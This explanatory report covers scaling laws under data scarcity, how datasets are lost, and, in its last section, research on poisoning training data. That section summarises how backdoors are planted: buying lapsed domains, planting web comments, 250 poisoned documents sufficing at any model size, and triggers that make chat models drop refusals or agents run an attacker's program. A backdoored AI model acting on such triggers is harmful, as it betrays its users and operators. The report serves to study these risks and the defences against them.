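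Kim and colleagues used weight decay to fix the overfitting they had seen with 200 million tokens. The usual setting is 0.1. When they tuned it separately for each model size, the best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. Loss then fell steadily with model size instead of turning upward, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

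with N in billions. The fit implies that even an infinitely large model could not get below 3.43 with this recipe and dataset. The best loss under the standard recipe was 3.75.

Training several models with different random seeds and averaging their outputs, called ensembling, brought the loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to do this. Separately trained models learn somewhat different patterns, so each supplies some of what the others miss. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

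Kim and colleagues expressed these gains in data by training models with the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolating to find how many tokens the recipe would need to match each result. Tuning weight decay was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much data, and all the changes together were equivalent to having 5.17 times as much. Both figures refer to estimated limits that no finite amount of compute can reach. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

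An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to train and run as one of its members. A single small model trained on the original data together with text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run. These methods mainly require extra compute, whereas many of the defences against poisoning in later sections use up data.

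Lovelace and colleagues' law roughly explains why weight decay helps. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. But it also made models slightly worse when every token was new, so strong weight decay helps only when there is enough compute to repeat the data several times. With 250 million unique tokens, they calculated that strong weight decay would become the better choice above about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, it gave a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the standard setting.

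The standard-setting result also shows a weakness in the law. For 10^19 operations, the configuration it predicted to be best was a model with 3 billion parameters trained for two epochs. This did slightly worse than the 22.91 reached by the configuration predicted for half as much compute. Extrapolating to a much larger model had worked with 500 million tokens but did not improve the result here.

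### Laws that link model size and data

In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of more data is the same for every model size, because data and parameters have separate terms. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The researchers tuned the number of epochs, the weight decay and the size of the training steps for every combination of model size and token count. Larger models gained more from extra data, since the smaller ones could not make full use of the data they already had.

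Xu and colleagues proposed a law, which they call SoftQ, that puts both inputs inside one bracket:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Whichever input is scarcer has more influence on the loss, and ρ sets how sharply that influence shifts from one input to the other. SoftQ does not include the number of epochs because it predicts the best loss a developer can reach after tuning. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the effective-data formula. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better than the other laws.

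Bryant and Liu designed a law for a wider range of conditions, including datasets so small that a model learns almost nothing. Writing T for the total number of examples seen, including repeats, their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is small, the law behaves much like Chinchilla's with an added overfitting term. When h is very large, the loss levels off at L₀, the loss from guessing without any information. The overfitting term does not depend on the number of epochs because Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss during each run rather than the final loss. They were therefore predicting the result for a developer who stops training when the loss is lowest. Finding that point requires held-out examples, which leaves slightly less data for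 training.

Bryant and Liu tested their law on four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language-model runs. For each set, they held back either the runs that used the most compute or those with the most unique data, and predicted them from the rest. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. The exceptions were one test on handwritten digits and one on simple children's stories.

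A law developed for web text can fail badly in science. In one experiment, Bryant and Liu trained models to imitate a simulation of fluid flowing through a porous material. They refitted the Chinchilla law and the effective-data formula to the runs that used less compute, then used both to predict the runs that used the most. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.4 under the Chinchilla law and 1.2 under the effective-data formula. In the same kind of test on the runs behind the original Chinchilla paper, the Chinchilla law's typical error was only about 2%. Bryant and Liu also warn that the constants in their own law apply to one type of model, one source of data and one training recipe. The hospital would therefore have to fit its own law, for example by training models on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 of its records.

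### When only part of the data is scarce

Developers often have little of the data they care about most but plenty of related data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In their main experiment, they limited German text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with English text that never ran out.

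The number of times each German token appears is the German share of training multiplied by the total number of training tokens, divided by the number of unique German tokens. The models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so a model with 539 million parameters trained on about 54 billion tokens. With 50 million unique German tokens, the best German share for this model was 1.9%, so each token appeared about 20 times. For a model with 101 million parameters, which trained on far fewer tokens, the best share was 9.5%, or about 19 appearances. Similar patterns held for French, Swahili and mathematics.

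Sedova and colleagues found that loss on German text was lowest when the German data were repeated 15 to 20 times alongside fresh English text. They contrast this with the common advice to stop at four epochs, but four epochs is roughly the point where repeated data becomes noticeably worse than fresh data, not where loss is lowest. Muennighoff and colleagues had already found worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs without mixing in other text. There is still good reason to expect mixtures to tolerate more repetition, because the model keeps learning about language in general from the fresh English text, which also makes it harder to fit the German examples too closely.

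The same experiments suggest that developers should not filter scarce data too strictly. When Sedova and colleagues trained on the highest-quality 1% of a web dataset, mixed with unfiltered text, the model soon overfit. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80, compared with 2.33 with a broader selection from the top 10%. Text from a different domain can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that making half the training data Python code gave results on ordinary language tasks comparable to having twice as much text.

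### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model is trained to fill in tokens hidden at random, whereas an ordinary language model is trained to predict the next token. Different tokens are hidden in each epoch, so repeated text gives the diffusion model a new problem each time. According to Xu and colleagues, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) is one of two papers that reported lower losses for diffusion models than for ordinary models when data was limited.

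Xu and colleagues reproduced that result at the usual weight decay. With 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. These losses do not show which model is better, because the diffusion figure is an upper limit on the true loss. But most of the original gap seems to have come from regularising the ordinary model too little.

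Random masking did have some benefit of its own. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the original text and copies with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, even with strong weight decay, and they estimate that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

### How far the forecasts reach

Within the range of these experiments, loss is now quite predictable even when data repeats, but the largest models are far outside that range. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 45,000 times as many as the largest dataset in Lovelace and colleagues' repeated runs. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, and Xu and colleagues up to 400 million. The 2023 experiments come closest, with up to 178 billion unique tokens, about one two-hundredth of Qwen3's total.

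Two versions of Lovelace and colleagues' law can give very different predictions for much larger models. If the numbers of parameters and unique tokens both grow 1,000-fold, the penalty in the simple version stays the same, because it depends only on their ratio. In the flexible version, the penalty grows about 30-fold with the constants for standard weight decay, but falls by about 30% with those for strong weight decay. The flexible version fits the small experiments better, but that is weak evidence about models 1,000 times larger.

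Estimates of the lowest possible loss with unlimited data are even less reliable. Kim and colleagues' fits give values between 1.89 and 1.96, while Xu and colleagues' fit gives 0.31. Both teams took their text from the same web dataset, and differences in their set-ups could hardly explain a sixfold gap. The more likely reason is that their datasets cover too narrow a range of sizes. Over a few hundred million tokens, a loss that falls slowly toward a low limit looks almost the same as one that falls faster toward a higher limit.

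Repetition has less effect on forecasts of when developers will use up the available text. Epoch AI's estimate of 2028 already assumes that repetition makes the stock three to five times as useful. Raising this multiplier to the 2023 ceiling of 16 would delay the date by only one to two years, because demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year.

### Differences between repeated runs

With a well-tuned recipe, the final loss seems to vary little between runs even when data are scarce. Kim and colleagues trained five models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.008, or about 0.2%. That is larger than the differences of 0.03% to 0.06% between the trillion-token runs in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, though model size and much else also differed. According to Kim and colleagues' data law, a seed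 one standard deviation better than average lowers the loss about as much as 2% more data would.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the fit for the limit of the weight-decay recipe with three sets of seeds, and the estimates varied by at most 0.02. An error of that size would change the estimated data saving by about 6%. The 5.17-fold figure is less certain because it depends on several rounds of curve fitting, each using the results of the last as its data. The repeated fits did not cover that procedure, and they advise treating their limits as rough estimates.

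Small improvements are easier to detect when each method uses the same seeds. For Xu and colleagues' smallest model, masking reduced the loss by only 0.006 on average, less than the standard deviation in Kim and colleagues' runs. But the loss fell with all five seeds, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

### From loss to performance on tasks

A lower loss usually goes with better performance on tasks, but the two don't track each other exactly. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran standard tests only at the end. On three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, their best ensemble scored about 9% higher on average than their best model without strong weight decay. However, scores on these tests started to fall only after about twice as many epochs as the loss took to start rising, so a developer who stopped at the lowest loss would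 have missed some of the improvement.

Lovelace and colleagues scored their models on 19 language tasks by how well each model predicted the correct answers. At a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the model planned with the penalty law had the lowest perplexity and the best task score. The model planned with the effective-data formula had a perplexity about one point lower than the model planned with Chinchilla, but a worse task score. In another comparison, strong weight decay slightly worsened perplexity but improved the task score.

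Individual task results can also give a misleading impression of progress. Xu and colleagues report that masking raised their largest model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the improved model was only slightly better than guessing. Most of the other changes in accuracy were about as large as the margin of error. The models had learned from only 100 million unique tokens, which may be too few for these tests to distinguish between them.

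## What is lost when a dataset is wiped out?

The calculations so far assume that a developer keeps the data it has collected, but data can disappear through fires, software errors, dead web links, legal orders and decisions by publishers. Two of the best-documented disasters, in South Korea and Japan, show how easily a large store of files can vanish, though neither is known to have involved training data.

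### Fires and software errors

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, the fire took down 96 government systems, 95 of which had backups. The exception was G-Drive, an online store holding about 858 terabytes of officials' working files. In The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, a ministry official describes G-Drive as high-capacity, low-performance storage that had no backup.

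Reports differ on how many people lost files. The Asia Business Daily gives 125,000 actual users, while *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) gives about 750,000 officials. The larger number may include everyone entitled to use the drive. TechRadar's estimate that around 17% of central government officials were affected is consistent with this, since 125,000 is about 17% of 750,000.

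Officials also file documents for approval in a separate system, so the ministry believes that final reports survive. Drafts and working data had no such second copy, and staff at one ministry had kept all their work on G-Drive instead of on their own computers. State auditors blamed the fire on unlicensed subcontractors, who had replaced batteries without cutting the power to the rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The government took 95 days to restore all its online services.

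Over two days in December 2021, a faulty backup program deleted about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, from the storage of Kyoto University's supercomputer. The university's notice, *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), lists 14 affected research groups, four of which could not recover their files from backup. The Stack, a technology news site, traced the error to an update from the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The program should have removed only old log files, but it deleted almost everything more than ten days old. An error that deletes files by age is especially dangerous for training data, because nobody edits a finished dataset, so it soon looks like an old file that nobody needs.

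### Datasets made of links

Dead links destroy machine-learning data. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, takes this form because of copyright and the cost of bandwidth, according to Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026), in *Theia*. When a website removes an image, every later copy of the dataset lacks it.

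CommonPool, a list of links to 12.8 billion captioned images, shows roughly how fast links fail. Its makers had downloaded every image before they released the list in April 2023. Two years later, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tried a random sample of 12.8 million links, and 21.4% failed. If links keep failing at that rate, about 11% a year, half the list will be gone a little under six years after the release.

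*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for far more links from the same project. The team had tried 372 million links by 3 April 2026, and 76.1% returned a file. The two results do not show a trend, because the teams tried different selections of links. Only 39.6% of the links in the later study yielded a usable image, mostly because the team rejected small pictures.

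Some of the missing images still exist. In 19% of the failures that Hong and colleagues recorded, the website refused access. In the larger download, refusals made up 27% of failures, about the same as pages that the server could not find. A refusal may come from general protection against automated traffic, but many site owners have also tried to keep AI developers away through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated programs may visit. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) also mentions the photo site Flickr, which has restricted access to its openly licensed images. Permission or payment could restore access to a closed site, but not to a deleted one.

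The failure rates also understate how much is closed. The standard tool for downloading CommonPool does not check robots.txt files, which have no legal force, so a developer who obeyed them all would get fewer images.

Link decay had already reduced the supply of images before CommonPool was built. *DataComp* (2023) reports that about 40 billion links from web snapshots yielded 16.8 billion images, although limits on download speed caused some of the failed downloads. Links in research papers seem to last longer. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) reports problems with about 15% of the links to data and methods in papers from 2011, compared with under 5% for 2021.

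### Withdrawals, deletion orders and closures

LAION-5B, another list of image links, disappeared because the nonprofit that assembled it, LAION, withdrew it. The list had more than 5.8 billion entries, and developers used parts of it to train image generators including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION took down the whole dataset and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. Researchers had no official copy for eight months, until LAION released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024.

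LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford report, though many were probably already dead. It also removed every entry that had both a very high score from an automatic image filter and suspicious words in its text. This second step removed about 65 million entries (1.1% of the dataset), or roughly 29,000 for each matched link. A stricter version, which also excludes most sexual content, lost 176 million entries (3.0%). The true reduction may be larger, because the published total of 5.53 billion entries is at least 200 million lower than it would be if only the 65 million had been removed.

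Regulators can order deletion too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading customers about face recognition and about keeping their pictures. The company had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, as well as the face-recognition models it had developed from customers' photos, so what those models had learned was also lost.

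A public data series can end without anyone deleting a record. The Demographic and Health Surveys had interviewed households in about 90 countries since the 1980s, and researchers had used the results to train models that estimate poverty from satellite images. In early 2025 the US government stopped paying for the programme. Other funders later continued some of the work, and the old surveys still exist, but nobody can go back and interview households in a year the survey missed.

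### The cost to the next model

Suppose that a fraction f of a dataset survives, and that the survivors are a random sample of the whole. A developer who trains a new model on them has f × D tokens instead of D, so the data term in the Chinchilla law becomes

B/(fD)^β = f^−β × B/D^β

The data term therefore rises by a factor of f^−β, regardless of the dataset's original size. The table uses β = 0.3.

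| Share of data lost | Data term multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 3% (LAION's stricter version) | 1.01 |
| 21.4% (CommonPool after two years) | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 90% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 4.0 |

Losing a small share of a dataset does little harm because the last examples added helped least. For the same reason, each further loss of the same size does more harm than the one before. The uncertainty in β matters most for large losses. When 90% of the data disappears, the part of the model's error that depends on dataset size grows by a factor of 1.9 with the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, and by 2.3 with Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.37.

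The more a model was limited by data, the more its total loss rises when data is lost. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, losing 90% of its training text would have raised Chinchilla's loss of about 2 by roughly 0.1. That increase is larger than the reduction the model would have gotten from 14 times as much compute.

The formula underestimates the damage for developers who already repeat their data, because having fewer unique tokens also increases overfitting. In the earlier example using Lovelace and colleagues' law, the data term and the overfitting penalty added up to 0.78 at the best number of epochs, about eight. If half the 200 million unique tokens disappear, the best number falls to six or seven and the sum rises by 50%, to about 1.17. The data term alone would rise by 35%, given the law's exponent of 0.43. A smaller model or stronger weight decay could recover part of the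 difference.

### Why rare cases matter more

The survival formula describes average loss, which can hide a complete failure on a small group. Suppose ten of the invented hospital's 100,000 patients had a dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic. If the hospital loses a random 90% of its records, one of those ten patients' records will remain on average, and there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none will. Under the formula, the data term doubles whether or not any of the ten remain. But a model trained on no examples of the reaction has little basis for predicting it, and the average loss would barely show the failure because these patients are only 0.01% of the total.

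Even when some examples survive, losing the same share of records hurts a model's performance more on a small group than on a large one. If the model had to learn about each group separately and the same constants applied, the data term for a group of ten records would be about 16 times as large as for a group of 100,000. Halving both groups would raise both terms by 23%, so the increase in loss would be about 16 times as large for the small group. Real models apply some of what they learn from common cases to rare ones, so the difference should be smaller.

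Real losses are also unlikely to be random. If all ten reactions happened in one unit, and a failed disk held only that unit's records, the hospital might lose only 1% of its data but every example of the reaction. The formula would give a rise of 0.3%. The program in Kyoto selected files by age, and websites that block crawlers may differ from those that don't. Hong and colleagues list missing images as a possible source of bias in their study of CommonPool.

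### How long recovery takes

If new data arrives at a steady rate of F items a year, a dataset of D items regains its former size after

(1 − f) × D/F years

The hospital holds five years of records, so it would need two and a half years to replace half of them and five years to replace them all. If it also lost the files of patients whose one-year follow-up was still running, it would have to wait up to another year. An interruption in collection would add to the delay. At 20,000 records a year, the hospital would miss about 5,200 more records in a stoppage as long as South Korea's 95 days.

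When the hospital regains its former number of records, it is still behind, because its dataset would have kept growing without the loss. Five years after losing everything, it would have 100,000 records instead of 200,000, and its data term would be 23% higher than without the loss. After 20 years, it would have 400,000 records instead of 500,000, and its data term would be 7% higher. The gap stays at 100,000 records, but it matters less as the total grows.

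When data loses value with age, the damage fades faster. If V is the value of the stock just before the loss, counted in current records, and that value halves every h years, then after t years the hospital is behind by

(1 − f) × V × 2^(−t/h)

The effect is clearer with a longer archive. Suppose a hospital has collected 20,000 records a year for 40 years and loses them all. The table shows how long it would take to regain part of its former useful stock, assuming the seven-year half-life borrowed from Reddit.

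| Share of former useful stock regained | Records that keep their value | Records that lose half their value every 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 36 years | 22 years |
| 100% | 40 years | 40 years |

Full recovery takes 40 years in both columns because rebuilding an archive at a constant rate takes as long as building it did. But if the records age, the hospital regains half the value in seven years because much of what it lost was already out of date. After that, its data term is at most 23% above the old level. So a fire would do the most lasting damage to a large archive that ages slowly.

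### Data that nobody can collect again

Money shortens these waits only if someone can repeat the work that produced the data. A laboratory can determine a protein structure again for around $100,000. A physicist who still has the code and settings can rerun a simulation, so replacing any simulation results among Kyoto's lost files may have taken only computing time. The robotics company Generalist could replace all 270,000 hours of its recordings in about six months at its claimed rate of 10,000 hours a week.

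Records of events are different, because no budget would let meteorologists observe the weather of 1979 again. If a type of storm has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the average wait for another is 50 years, and that one would be a different storm in a changed climate. But new patients' records can replace the hospital's lost ones for prediction as long as treatments and the population stay much the same, because data from the same distribution is as good for that purpose as the original.

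Web text is partly replaceable. A developer can crawl the web again and get as many tokens as before, but not the same ones. *Public Domain 12M* cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. A new crawl would also contain more AI-generated text than one from before ChatGPT. Old snapshots such as Common Crawl's therefore can't be recreated, even though web text in general is plentiful.

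### What a trained model keeps

Losing a dataset does not damage a model already trained on it. The model still gives the same predictions, and a developer can fine-tune it on new data. Its parameters hold general patterns from the lost examples and sometimes near-copies of the examples themselves. Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies that extracted personal information from ChatGPT and almost exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion.

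Most of a large dataset cannot survive in the weights of a model trained on it, because the model is too small. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much. A large model trained on a small dataset might retain a bigger share, but its developer would still need a way to tell real records from plausible invented ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) describes an experiment that extracted training text from ChatGPT. The researchers did not have OpenAI's dataset, so they built a substitute to check the output against.

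Without the original data, a developer also loses the benefit of later improvements in training. Kim and colleagues' better recipe had about the same effect as using five times as much data, but a developer could apply it only to text it still had. The alternative is to train a new model to imitate the old one. Giano and colleagues describe methods that use the old model to generate artificial images for training the new one. They warn that poor captions would pass errors on to the new model. One of the captioning models they tried described a crashed military aircraft as a half-sunk boat.

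Losing data also makes it harder to audit what a model was trained on. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 2.3 billion images from LAION's lists of links. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) tried a selection of these links for *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* and found that about 10% were dead, so they could not be certain which images had been used for training. Cooper concludes that dead links make it impossible to reproduce LAION-5B in full.

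A trained model is poor evidence of whether a particular image was in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues also tested methods that try to infer this, for example by checking whether the model's loss on the image is unusually low. These methods had looked very effective on models fine-tuned on a small set of similar pictures, because such models overfit. They did much worse on the original Stable Diffusion when the researchers compared training images with similar images from outside the training set.

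A developer who has lost the dataset also cannot reliably correct a model trained on it, because the bad examples can no longer be removed and the model retrained on the rest. LAION could delete links from its list, but this did not change the models already trained on the images. If the hospital still had its records, it could delete the 1,000 false implant outcomes and retrain on the other 99,000. If it had only the model, it could not do this even with a complete list of the affected patients. It could try to adjust the parameters to cancel the effect of the false outcomes, but it would have no model trained only on the sound records to compare the result with.

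## How are datasets poisoned, and how much poison does it take?

Poisoning is harder to notice than data loss, which developers usually notice because files are missing or downloads fail. A poisoned dataset keeps its size, and a model trained on it may still pass all its usual tests.

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, for instance by scrambling a large share of the labels. That takes a lot of bad data, and the developer can see the damage in the loss. Others want the model to give wrong answers about one subject to anyone who asks, as with the altered implant records at the invented hospital. A backdoor is more selective. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small mark on a scan, so tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the problem.

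### Where attackers can alter data

Data is easiest to alter at the source. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or leave a comment on a blog, and a hospital clerk can enter a false outcome. The people who label data can also poison it, since developers rely on contractors to describe images and on users to rate a chatbot's answers. After collection, anyone with access to the stored files can change them. A developer who fine-tunes a model that someone else trained on poisoned data can also inherit the effects.

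Datasets made of links can also be poisoned between listing and download. The developer receives whatever each web address serves on the day of the download, and the address may have changed hands since it was listed. The dead links that shrink these datasets add to the risk, because a stranger can buy a domain after its registration lapses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured this risk in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). They calculated that in 2022 about $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images (around 40,000) in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They did not poison the dataset.

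They also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. A malicious edit can stay in the snapshot even if volunteers soon remove it from the live site. The team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, according to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

Most training text, however, comes from ordinary web pages. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They asked whether someone could poison other web pages through public comment sections, which propagandists use to try to reach human readers.

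Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3. The planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where they survived passed all the quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%, the estimated chance that an attempt to poison a random page would reach the training data.

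Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Advertisements did not reach the training text, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the archive is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to attempt to poison every page to reach that figure. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators and spam protection not visible in a saved page, and other developers may filter more strictly. It therefore shows that this kind of poisoning is possible, but not that anyone could do it on that scale.

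### How many documents are enough?

Earlier studies measured poison as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If an attacker always needed a fixed share, larger datasets would be safer because the attacker would have to poison more documents.

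Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran the largest poisoning experiment published up to then. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

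The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure its effect, the team gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed, so the threshold in these experiments was between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

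The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest, which had more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for every size, when the models had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many appeared in the same training step, which is unlikely when poison is scattered through web text.

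Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

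Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to both sets of fine-tuning runs. According to these formulas, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three to five. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of poisoned examples needed can depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number ranged from 20 to 90 as the learning rate varied. A count measured under one training recipe may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same data.

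### Why more clean data gives little protection

More clean data does protect against some attacks. Suppose that 10,000 of the hospital's patients received the implant and 2,000 of them had a bad outcome. Changing 1,000 of those outcomes to good ones would cut the recorded rate from 20% to 10%. In a hospital network with ten times as many implant patients and the same initial rate, 1,000 changes would cut it only to 19%. To shift the rate by a given amount, an attacker has to alter a fixed share of the records, so a larger dataset requires more changes.

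A backdoor works differently because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean data. The model learns to respond to the trigger from the poisoned examples, and almost nothing in the clean examples counteracts this. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution. Souly and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although their experiments did not test it separately.

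If the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor stays about the same as a dataset grows, the fraction of the dataset that must be poisoned falls. Doubling the dataset halves that fraction and leaves the attacker with the same amount of work. It may even make the attack easier, because a larger dataset usually draws on more websites or contributors, and any of them could supply the poison.

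Training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken an attack. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Further clean training also weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, but slowly. Mixing the same clean data in with the poison did not have this effect, presumably because the model kept training on new poisoned examples. A developer can use this defence only with data known to be clean.

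A model's beliefs can also depend on the number of poisoned examples when clean text contains little about the subject. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a model trained without poison. The token counts are based on about 40 training tokens per parameter.

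| Parameters | Poison share of tokens | Approximate poison tokens | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

The share of poison differs tenfold between the second and third rows, but the amounts of poison are similar, and so are the increases. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in size. Each experiment also drew its poison from only 40 short texts, so the larger amounts repeated those texts many times.

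The 250-document figure does not apply directly to poisoning through comments. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting 250 poisoned pages into a dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. But their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would contain only about 3% of the poison used in the gibberish experiment.

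### From gibberish to harmful actions

Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models that had only learned to predict text. Companies that sell chatbots or agents train their models much further, first on examples of good answers and then on feedback about the models' own answers. Souly and colleagues did not show that their gibberish backdoor would survive this further training.

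Tests of the language-switching backdoor suggest that further training can remove some backdoors. After Pythia was trained on German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. These examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had implanted, whereas a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct.

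Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then trained the models further, using only clean data, to act as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it met the trigger.

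With a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that someone had to place in material the agent would read. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, so the chance on any one try can be much lower. They argue that the measure is fair because an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

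Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never gave the malicious command. After the first stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter models also scored about the same as a clean model on a set of standard tests, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3%.

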